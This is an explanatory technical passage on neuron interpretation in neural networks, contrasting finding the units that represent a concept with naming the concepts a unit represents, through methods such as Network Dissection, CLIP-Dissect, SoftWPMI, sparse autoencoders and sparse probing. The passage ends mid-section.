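# Finding the units that represent a concept, and naming the concepts a unit represents

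## The two questions, the units and the similarity score

Neuron interpretation is a branch of interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. Researchers try to connect individual parts of a network with concepts they can name, such as "dog", "striped" or "past tense". They ask which parts of the network represent a given concept, and which concepts a given part represents. Many methods answer both questions using the same table of similarity scores, with one score for each pair of a part and a concept. The two answers can disagree even though they come from the same scores, and even when the table has only nine entries.

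### Units and their activations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number in that position for a given input. In the language model BERT base, for example, the output of each layer block has 768 neurons (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*).

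In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the usual counterpart of a neuron is a channel, a filter that slides across the image and produces a grid of activations. Researchers often reduce the grid to a single number by taking its mean or maximum, as Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) point out in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. The choice can matter for small objects, because a dog in one corner of a photograph may raise the maximum while barely changing the mean.

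*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses *unit* for any part of a network that gives one number per input and can have a meaning of its own. Units include neurons, channels and directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and its activation is the corresponding weighted sum of their activations.

Directions became popular because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active for both tigers and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cautions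 that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The usual tool for finding better directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It rewrites those activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the layer's list of activations, the SAE computes

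$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = Dz,$$

where $\sigma$ is typically a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The list $z$ is usually several times longer than $h$. Each column of $D$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ gives the strength of that direction for the current input. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

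The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training could lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns of $D$ to compensate, so builders of SAEs usually fix the columns at length one. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries.

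The directions that an SAE learns are its *features*. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. The SAE's training objective includes neither concepts nor the model's later behaviour, so an SAE feature still has to be interpreted, just as a neuron does.

### Concepts and the data that stand for them

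"Concept" is harder to define. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable piece of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. Methods that attach words to units need a narrower definition, in which a concept is a property that people can name. In practice, a text or a set of examples specifies that property. Yan and colleagues treat a concept as a function that takes an input and returns the probability that the concept is present. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the set of inputs to which it applies. These last two definitions are equivalent if the function returns only 0 or 1.

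To compute with these definitions, researchers need a probing dataset and a concept set. The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which they record a unit's activations. With 10,000 probing images, each unit has a list of 10,000 activations, and a concept can have a list of 10,000 presence values, which come from human annotators or another model. The concept set is the list of words or phrases that researchers can use to name a unit. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

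The dataset and the concept set both limit which concepts can be found. A unit that represents violins will look inert on a dataset without violins. If "violin" is missing from the concept set, the method will give the unit the next best word, perhaps "guitar" or "wood", unless it can leave a unit unlabeled.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

Several methods take their scores from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to have a model predict the exact words that accompany each image, but found this inefficient, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which text in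 a batch belongs to which image.

A training step begins with a batch of $N$ pairs. The encoders turn each image and each text into a vector, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. The result is an $N\times N$ table in which $N$ entries belong to true pairs and the other $N^2-N$ to wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had about 1.07 billion entries. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine of image $i$ with text $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

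$$-\log\frac{\exp(\kappa s_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(\kappa s_{ij})},$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale factor that CLIP learns along with everything else. A mirror-image term asks the same of each text, with the sum running over images, and the total loss averages the two. Training lowers the loss by raising the cosines of true pairs relative to those of wrong pairs. The outcome is a shared embedding space, in which images and texts with related meanings are meant to lie close together.

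CLIP classifies a photograph by embedding the candidate labels as texts and picking the label with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. The same method can name a unit once the unit has a vector in this space, although closeness in the space may not always reflect shared meaning.

A cosine of 0.3 between an image and a text is fairly high for CLIP. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to grade image captions, found no negative cosines, and the values were generally between about zero and 0.4. Small differences also matter, at least in CLIP's own training task, where the scale factor $\kappa$ can rise to 100. At that setting, a text whose cosine with the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight.

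### Two questions put to one table

Sajjad and colleagues stated the two questions formally for a model and a set of its neurons. The first objective is to rank the neurons with respect to a given concept, and the second is to find the set of concepts that a given neuron represents. They call methods for the first "Neuron Search" and methods for the second "Concept Search". (They add a third objective, to find groups of neurons that encode similar knowledge, which involves no naming.) Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, call going from a concept to units *localisation* and going from a unit to concepts *description*.

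Let $s(u,c)$ be the similarity score of unit $u$ and concept $c$. Shi and colleagues define both tasks as a choice of the $\tau$ highest scores:

$$L_c=\operatorname{top}_\tau\{s(u_i,c)\}_{u_i\in U},\qquad D_u=\operatorname{top}_\tau\{s(u,c_j)\}_{c_j\in C}.$$

$U$ is the set of all units under study and $C$ is the concept set. $L_c$ compares units for a fixed concept, and $D_u$ compares concepts for a fixed unit. With $\tau=1$, description returns the single best concept, which is how Yan and colleagues define the task. They also show that the score $s$ need not be a cosine, since methods that measure overlap, classification accuracy or mutual information all fit the same form and differ in how they compute $s$.

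The table below shows the scores, with units as rows and concepts as columns. We localise a concept by reading down its column and describe a unit by reading along its row. The numbers are invented but are in the normal range for CLIP.

| | dog | fur | wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Unit 2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Unit 3 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

To find the unit for "dog", we compare the scores in the first column (0.31, 0.27 and 0.14) and choose the highest, which belongs to unit 1. To name unit 1, we compare the scores in its row and choose "fur" (0.34) over "dog" (0.31). So the best unit for "dog" is named "fur". Unit 2 is named "dog", because 0.27 is the highest score in its row, yet it ranks below unit 1 in the search for "dog". Unit 2 doesn't have the highest score in any column, so a search that returns one unit would not return it for any of the three words.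 Unit 1 and "fur" are each other's best match. So are unit 3 and "wheel", although their score is only 0.20, well below unit 2's 0.27 for "dog".

Both results are correct, because "Which unit is most dog-like?" compares units, while "What is this unit most like?" compares concepts. But it is easy to mistake the answer to one question for the answer to the other. Suppose a team names every unit in a model, stores the names, and later looks up "dog" in order to switch the concept off. They find unit 2 and leave unit 1 untouched, even though unit 1 has a higher score for "dog". Longer lists help somewhat. With $\tau=2$, the search for "dog" returns both units, and the description of unit 1 becomes "fur, dog". But unit 2 then also gets the name "fur", with a score of only 0.22, and unit 3 gets "dog", with a score of only 0.14.

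### Why people ask

People who ask for localisation already have a concept in mind, often because they want to audit a model for something it should not be using. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) searched an image classifier for "person", and the closest neurons included one for hijabs and one for dark skin. The dark-skin neuron also contributed to the class "steel drum", which they flag as a possible fairness problem. A search for "watermark" found neurons for watermarks and other text laid over images, a kind of artefact that earlier researchers had found more or less by chance.

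An auditor who finds no neuron for a forbidden concept has not shown that the model lacks the concept. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that their model CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but when they looked for a "San Francisco" neuron, they found none. They suspect that the information is encoded in a direction in activation space or in some more complicated structure.

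Steering is the other common reason to localise. Once researchers know which units are associated with a concept, they can change those units' activations and observe the output. Shi and colleagues do this by multiplying the activations by a constant or adding a constant to them. Sajjad and colleagues describe an earlier case in machine translation, where certain neurons had positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past-tense ones, and changing those values switched the tense of the translation.

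Description suits people who do not know what they are looking for. OpenAI's researchers went through CLIP's neurons and found one that responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. They also found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, which few would have thought to search for. Dreyer and colleagues tried to label the units behind their classifier's "Ox" class from a prepared list of concepts. Some units matched no concept on the list better than they matched an empty text. The researchers inspected these by hand and linked them to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which all happened to accompany oxen in the training photographs. They would have missed these links if the method had been forced to name every unit.

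Researchers disagree about how useful SAE features are for each purpose. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) divide tasks into those where the concept is an input, known beforehand, and those where it is an output. They report that SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler tools on the first kind. In a comparison of steering methods, for example, researchers picked the SAE feature that best predicted a concept and increased it, which worked less well than asking the model to include the concept. Simpler tools are less useful for the second kind, such as finding out which concepts predict that readers will engage with a headline, because someone has to specify the concept first. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are most useful for discovery. They also mention newer, better results on known concepts, so the division may not last. The weaker results on known concepts are a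 reason for some caution about using localisation to control a model, but much less about using it to inspect one.

### Where the scores come from

Researchers disagree most about how to fill in the table. Oikarinen and Weng compare a unit's activations across a probing dataset with the presence of each concept in the same images, as measured by CLIP. Others start from labelled examples of a concept and look for the units whose activations best separate those examples from everything else. Dreyer and colleagues collect the image patches that activate a unit most strongly, average their embeddings in a CLIP-like model, and use the average as the unit's vector. Shi and colleagues object that a large activation need not mean a large effect on the output, and train an encoder to place units in CLIP's space using both the input images and the classes the model predicts. Zhang and colleagues treat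 the relation between units and concepts as many-to-many, so mapping concepts to units need not be the reverse of mapping units to concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues examine the metrics used to tell a good match from a bad one, and find that many popular ones barely change even after massive changes to the concept labels.

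## Matching a unit's activations to a concept's presence in the data

The oldest automatic way to fill in the table treats each unit as a detector. On this view, a unit represents dogs if its activations are high on images that contain dogs and low on images that don't. We can test this without knowing how the unit works internally. The evidence is a record of the unit's behaviour over many inputs, so other people can check it on new data without training another network. However, the method has trouble separating correlated concepts. If dogs and grass always appear together in the data, a dog detector and a grass detector will have the same record.

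### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this view into a procedure for convolutional networks. They merged five image datasets into one, called Broden, in which most labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each unit $k$, they collect the activations at every position in every image and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. They then enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the labelled image and mark every position that reaches the threshold. The marked region is the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$. The pixels with the label $c$ form a second mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks, summed over images:

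$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the "dog" labels cover 3,000, and 400 pixels lie in both. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The fixed size of the masks keeps scores down, so this cut-off is stricter than it looks. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that using other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. When a unit passed the cut-off for several concepts, they named it after the highest-scoring one.

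Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction would match some concept, given 1,197 concepts to choose from. They randomly rotated the 256 axes of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Each new axis was a weighted mix of all the old units, and the layer as a whole kept exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching axis fell by 80%, so the matches depend on which directions are used. The test doesn't show whether well-chosen directions, such as those of an SAE, would match concepts better than neurons do.

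They also asked people whether each name fitted the image regions that most activated its unit. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already agreed with a human-written name (194 of the 256 in the last layer).

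The best evidence for the detector view came three years later, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which examined a network that classifies scenes, such as airfields and ski resorts. One of its units matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, although the network's training data had no labels for objects. The match also held on a different dataset, where a single threshold on the unit's activations separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (chance is 50%).

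In this version, a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to each pixel, replaced the human labels. This saves the work of labelling the probing images, but someone still has to label pixels to train the segmentation model, and the method can't identify units for concepts outside that training. The model's labels were also rough, with a mean IoU against human labels of only 23.4% for objects.

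### Replacing pixel labels with CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, needs no pixel labels. It takes only a set of $N$ unlabelled images and a list of $M$ words, and uses CLIP to estimate which words fit which images. The method has three steps.

1. CLIP embeds every image and every word. The inner product of image $i$'s vector $I_i$ with word $m$'s vector $T_m$ gives one entry of a matrix, $P_{im}=I_i\cdot T_m$. This is the cosine similarity if the vectors have length one. The column for "dog" then lists how well each image fits the word "dog".
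2. The network under study processes the same images. For each unit $k$, the mean of its activation grid on each image gives a list of $N$ numbers, $q_k$.
3. A similarity function compares $q_k$ with each column of $P$, and the unit takes the word with the highest score as its name.

Since the images and the words come from separate sources, changing the concept set means editing a text file. The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

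Most of the difficulty is in the third step, for which Oikarinen and Weng tried four functions. The simplest is the cosine of $q_k$ with the column $P_{:,m}$, which compares two lists of values over images, not two embeddings. It performed badly, and they suspect it gives too much weight to the thousands of images that barely activate the unit. The narrow range of CLIP's products probably contributes too. A column whose values all lie between 0.1 and 0.3 is close to constant, so the columns for different words point in similar directions.

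The second function, rank reorder, uses only the order of CLIP's products, not their size. It rearranges the unit's activations into the order of the concept's column, calls the result $q_k'$, and scores the match as $-\lVert q_k'-q_k\rVert_p$. Suppose a unit has activations of 5, 3 and 1 on three images, but CLIP ranks the second image as the most dog-like, then the first, then the third. The rearranged list is 3, 5, 1. With $p=3$, the value Oikarinen and Weng used, the score is $-(2^3+2^3)^{1/3}\approx-2.5$. If the two orders agreed, the score would be 0, the maximum.

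### Weighted pointwise mutual information

The other two functions start from $B_k$, the set of images that activate unit $k$ most strongly, and ask how probable a concept is given those images. To get probabilities, CLIP-Dissect applies a softmax to each row of $P$:

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{\exp(aP_{im})}{\sum_j \exp(aP_{ij})}.$$

The probabilities for one image add up to 1 over the whole concept set, and a larger $a$ concentrates them on the best-fitting words. The probability that the concept fits every image in $B_k$ is then the product

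$$p(t_m\mid B_k)=\prod_{x_i\in B_k}p(t_m\mid x_i).$$

Small differences accumulate in this product. If one word's entry in $P$ is 0.05 higher than another's on each of 28 images, then with $a=2$ the first word's product is about 16 times as large ($e^{2.8}$).

The product alone favours broad words, because "animal" fits nearly every picture that "dog" fits and many others besides. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) corrects for this by subtracting a term for how well the concept fits units in general:

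$$\text{wpmi}(t_m,k)=\log p(t_m\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t_m),\qquad p(t_m)\approx\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}p(t_m\mid B_j).$$

Here $C$ is the set of units in the layer, so $p(t_m)$ is the average of the products over all of them. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\lambda=1$, the score is the logarithm of the concept's probability on this unit's top images divided by its average probability on the top images of each unit in the layer.

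For example, take a unit with two top images, on each of which "dog" has a probability of 0.4 and "animal" has 0.5. Multiplying across the two images gives 0.16 for "dog" and 0.25 for "animal". Suppose the averages of these products over all units in the layer are 0.08 for "dog" and 0.20 for "animal".

| | Product for this unit | Average over units | Score with $\lambda=0$ | Score with $\lambda=1$ |
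|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.16 | 0.08 | -1.83 | 0.69 |
| animal | 0.25 | 0.20 | -1.39 | 0.22 |

Without the correction, the unit's name is "animal". With the full correction it is "dog", because this unit's images are twice as dog-like as a typical unit's but only 1.25 times as animal-like. The name changes at about $\lambda=0.49$. For WPMI, Oikarinen and Weng used $\lambda=0.6$, $a=2$ and the top 28 images.

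A fixed number of images is arbitrary, since one unit may respond to many images in the dataset and another to only a few. The fourth function, SoftWPMI, therefore gives each image a probability of belonging to $B_k$. Let $X_i$ be 1 if image $i$ belongs and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the probability that it belongs. The image's factor in the product is $p(t_m\mid x_i)^{X_i}$, which equals $p(t_m\mid x_i)$ if the image belongs and 1 if it doesn't. The expected value of the factor is

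$$w_i\,p(t_m\mid x_i)+(1-w_i)=1+w_i\big(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\big).$$

If the memberships are independent of each other, the expected value of the whole product is the product of these factors, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}[p(t_m\mid B_k)]=\sum_i\log\Big(1+w_i\big(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\big)\Big).$$

The correction term changes in the same way. If every $w_i$ is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary WPMI. In the example above, if the second image had only a 50% chance of belonging, its factor for "dog" would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, so the image would count for less.

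In practice, $w_i$ falls linearly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. These weights are almost identical, but they reduce the effect of outliers. In plain WPMI, one image with a "dog" probability of 0.0001 multiplies the product by 0.0001, which can be enough to rule out the concept. In the soft version, the same image in hundredth place multiplies the product by about 0.03.

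SoftWPMI uses 100 of the 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measures whether the concept fits the images that activate the unit most. The detector view requires more, since a detector should also be inactive when the concept is absent. Network Dissection comes closer to a two-sided test, because labelled pixels outside the unit's mask lower the IoU.

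### How well the names fit

A classifier's last layer has one unit per class, so the right name for each unit is known. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 last-layer units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the class names as the concept set. The table shows the percentage of units that received exactly the right name for each of three sets of probing images.

| Similarity function | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation |
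|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5 | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| Rank reorder | 36.3 | 57.5 | 89.8 |
| WPMI | 23.8 | 47.1 | 87.0 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2 | 70.5 | 95.0 |

The same activations and CLIP products give 15.9% with one similarity function and 95.0% with another, so a poor result from this kind of matching may reflect the function more than the units. Probing with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday categories, instead of the ImageNet images halves the accuracy of SoftWPMI.

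A fairer comparison with Network Dissection used a scene-classification network and took both the images and the concepts from Broden. On the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect was right for 58% of units and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's labels.

These are the easiest units to name, because each is trained to follow one class. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the WPMI settings that worked best on the last layer of a ResNet-50, so the test results partly reflect that tuning.

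In ordinary use, no list of candidate words is certain to contain the right one. To measure the effect of the list, Oikarinen and Weng tried lists of common English words and used a separate sentence-embedding model to compare the word chosen for each unit with the unit's class name. The average cosine similarity was 0.42 with 3,000 words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000, compared with 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves. Longer lists help, but even 20,000 words leave most of the gap to 0.97, since many classes have specific names that no common word matches.

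*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names a unit's concepts without a fixed list of candidates. A language model proposes concepts, a text-to-image model generates images of them, and the unit's activations on those images guide the next proposals. The paper reports that, on average, 25% of the concepts were ones that predefined vocabularies had missed.

Hidden units have no known correct names to compare with, so Oikarinen and Weng asked two evaluators to judge the names given to 500 randomly chosen units from ten layers of two networks. The evaluators saw the ten images that activated each unit most and decided whether the name matched. With "yes" counting as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average was 0.655, which Oikarinen and Weng read as good descriptions for 65.5% of the units. Layer averages ranged from 0.41 to about 0.8 and were highest in the first layers. In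 a larger study, paid raters gave the names an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale. They gave names drawn at random from the concept set an average of 2.61, so the raters were lenient, and the method's names scored about one point better than random ones.

Another test of hidden units avoids human judgement. For each image, Oikarinen and Weng found the unit in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the predicted class, and guessed the class from that unit's name alone. They were right for 10.3% of images, compared with 3.4% using names from Network Dissection. Both figures are low, but a unit often represents something other than the class it supports.

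CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a unit correctly even when the probing images do not contain the unit's concept. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of birds or dogs, yet with its images CLIP-Dissect gave the correct species to 22 of 59 last-layer units for birds and the correct breed to 46 of 118 units for dogs. It named one heron unit using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is possible because $P$ records how well each image fits a concept. A picture of a dolphin against blue water may score slightly higher for "heron" than a picture of a bus does, and may also activate the heron unit slightly more. Network Dissection could not do this, because the IoU is zero for any concept without labelled pixels. "Presence" is therefore a loose term for what CLIP-Dissect matches to a unit's activations, which is each image's similarity to the concept as measured by CLIP.

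### Where the names go wrong

The main limitation Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge is that their method ignores where in the image a unit is active, so it confuses low-level patterns with the objects that tend to display them. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labeled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". It entirely missed that a third unit responded to white backgrounds. Network Dissection has an advantage with such units because it can check whether the active region coincides with the striped pixels.

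Some units have no simple name. Oikarinen and Weng looked for a score that would identify them, and found that units with a SoftWPMI above 0.16 had an average description rating of 0.75, while the rest averaged 0.53. By this standard, 20 to 30% of the units they examined are uninterpretable. The 0.16 cut-off does not transfer easily to other settings because the score depends on the concept set and the probing images, as Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Colors to Classes*. They used each layer's mean score as the cut-off instead. Some units always score above the mean, however, so this cut-off can compare units within a layer but cannot show that a whole layer is uninterpretable.

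The names also inherit CLIP's weaknesses. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such descriptions, lists their reliance on CLIP as a drawback because CLIP is itself hard to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail where CLIP lacks expertise, as with astronomical images, and suggest replacing CLIP with a specialist model. Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, did this for breast X-rays, using a CLIP-like model trained on mammograms and radiology reports, and 763 concepts compiled with two radiologists. For one unit, all five of the best-scoring concepts contained the word "calcification", and all five of its top images showed calcifications. But the units they named in this experiment came from the image encoder of the same specialist model. If that encoder mistakes some artefact for a calcification, the units and the concept scores may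 well contain the same mistake, and the names will look right.

### Reading the scores by concept

To localise a concept rather than describe a unit, we rank the units within the concept's column of scores. The correction for common concepts doesn't change this ranking within a layer, because the term $\lambda\log p(t_m)$ is the same for every unit in the layer. Consider a second unit with a "dog" product of 0.20 and a "fur" product of 0.09, where the average for "fur" is 0.03. With $\lambda=1$ it is named "fur", because its "fur" product is three times the average and its "dog" product is only 2.5 times the average. Yet it ranks above the first unit for "dog", with 0.20 against 0.16. Comparing units from different layers is less safe, because each layer has its own average. A unit in a layer where few others are dog-like gets a higher corrected score for "dog" than an equally dog-like unit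 in a layer full of dog detectors.

SoftWPMI and the IoU suit this use better than rank reorder. As defined above, rank reorder gives a score near zero, the best possible, to any unit whose activations are all tiny. Such a unit could rank first in every column, so raw activations would need rescaling first. SoftWPMI avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the images, and the IoU avoids it because each unit has its own threshold.

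Bau and colleagues used the IoU in this direction in 2020, on a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the units of one layer by their IoU with "tree" and switched off the top 20. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, which showed that these units help to produce trees. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on the top 20 units for "door" added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or sky. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier study of such networks, also selected tree units by their measured effect on the output and compared them with the units that had the highest IoU.

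Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, did the same with CLIP-Dissect. To protect classifiers from adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that cause a wrong answer), they kept only the units that matter most for the predicted class. To find these units, they used the class names as the concept set and ranked the units for each class by SoftWPMI. As an alternative, they removed each unit in turn and measured how far the class's score fell. For 512 units, the SoftWPMI ranking took 2 minutes and the removals took 28. The faster ranking was slightly worse, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but it still made the classifiers more robust. Matching activations was therefore a faster substitute for measuring effects, at least for output classes and a layer near the end of the network.

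Other researchers take a shortcut and look up the concept among the units' names. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, with a model trained on video from a camera worn by a small child. They named its units with CLIP-Dissect and, for a concept such as "rug", took the highest-scoring unit with that name. Just under half of the 200 object classes in their test set appeared among the names, compared with about 28% for a copy of the network with random weights. Finding a unit with the right name is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Ke and colleagues also tested whether the unit's activation could pick out the right object from four pictures.

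The shortcut can also miss concepts. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) named the 65,536 features of an SAE and counted how many concepts appeared at least once among the names. The names covered 96.3% of Broden's concepts but only 28.0% of the 20,000 common English words, and the researchers concluded that the SAE fails to represent many of the concepts that users want. The count does not fully support this conclusion, because a word appears only if it scores higher than every other word for some feature. If "dog" always scores slightly higher than "hound", "hound" never appears, however well some features match it.

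An experiment on sound shows the opposite error, where the shortcut selects far too many units. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, adapted CLIP-Dissect to audio models and tried to make them forget one of 50 classes, such as "water drops". They gave each unit its three best-matching class names and switched off every unit that had the target among its names. In one model this removed about 3,300 units on average, and the model's confidence fell by 7.18 for the target class and by 7.41 for the others. Selecting units from free-text summaries of their top sounds worked better, with falls of 10.73 for the target and 6.83 for the others. The class names may have been wrong, or right but irrelevant to the output. But the selection rule would have been a problem even with good scores, because every unit had to take three of the 50 names. The average class therefore received 6% of all units, however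 poorly they matched it.

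## Finding units from labelled examples of a concept

A team that wants an audio model to forget water drops needs to find the units that behave differently when a recording contains water drops. It can collect recordings with and without water drops, run the model on both groups and compare the activations, without naming every unit. On this view, localisation (finding the units for a concept) is a separate problem from naming units, and it is better to start from known examples than to search a table of unit names for the concept.

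Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, separates the two tasks in the same way and considers localisation more important, partly because removing unwanted concepts from models requires it. Labelled examples can also define concepts that no single word captures, and researchers can check their choice of units on inputs they held back.

Comparing CLIP-Dissect's scores for one concept across units also locates units that represent the concept, but it relies on CLIP to estimate which images contain it. Labels are more reliable than these estimates, but someone has to supply them, and finding units this way doesn't show what else those units respond to.

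### Ranking units by the difference in means

The simplest method compares each unit's average activation in the two groups. Let $P$ be the inputs that contain the concept, $N$ those that lack it, and $a_{ij}$ the activation of unit $j$ on input $i$. The score is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}a_{ij}-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}a_{ij}.$$

Some versions take the absolute value, which also finds units whose activations drop when the concept appears. The method needs no training, only averages and a sort. But a unit with large activations can score highly without being selective, as in this invented example with three dogs and three other things.

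| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrier | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| poodle | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| greyhound | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| cat | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean for dogs | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean for the rest | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Unit 1 ranks first, but it responds to the cat as strongly as to the terrier, and no threshold on its activation classifies more than four of the six photographs correctly. Adding unit 2, which ranks second, gives at most five, because the greyhound and the horse have the same activations on both units. A classifier that can choose any two units will choose units 2 and 3, because predicting "dog" whenever their activations sum to more than 1.5 classifies all six photographs correctly.

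Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation would fix the ranking in this example. The scores would become about 0.8, 1.4 and 0.9, so units 2 and 3 would come first. But this method still scores each unit separately. If the layer contained a copy of unit 2, the copy would rank above unit 3, and the top two units would miss the greyhound.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used a ranking of this type on language models that they had trained to spot names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons for location names and removed the top half. In DistilBERT, a small language model, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that get flagged.)

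F1 fell by 94.9% for location names and by 96% for all names, so the damage was not specific to locations. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did more harm than removing the top-ranked half. Half the neurons is too many to remove when testing whether a ranking has found the right units.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. A sparse probe uses at most $k$ units, so training it also selects which units to use. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes for over 100 concepts, such as French text, Python code and the names of athletes, in seven language models.

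Choosing the units is the hard part, because there are too many combinations to test them all. One layer of their largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs and over 700 billion triples. A shortcut they call adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many units, keeps the units with the largest weights, retrains the probe on those, and repeats until only $k$ remain.

They also treat the choice as an exact optimisation problem, which Baker writes out as

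$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_n c_n\max\big(0,\,1-y_n(w^\top z_n+b)\big)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert w\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_0\le k.$$

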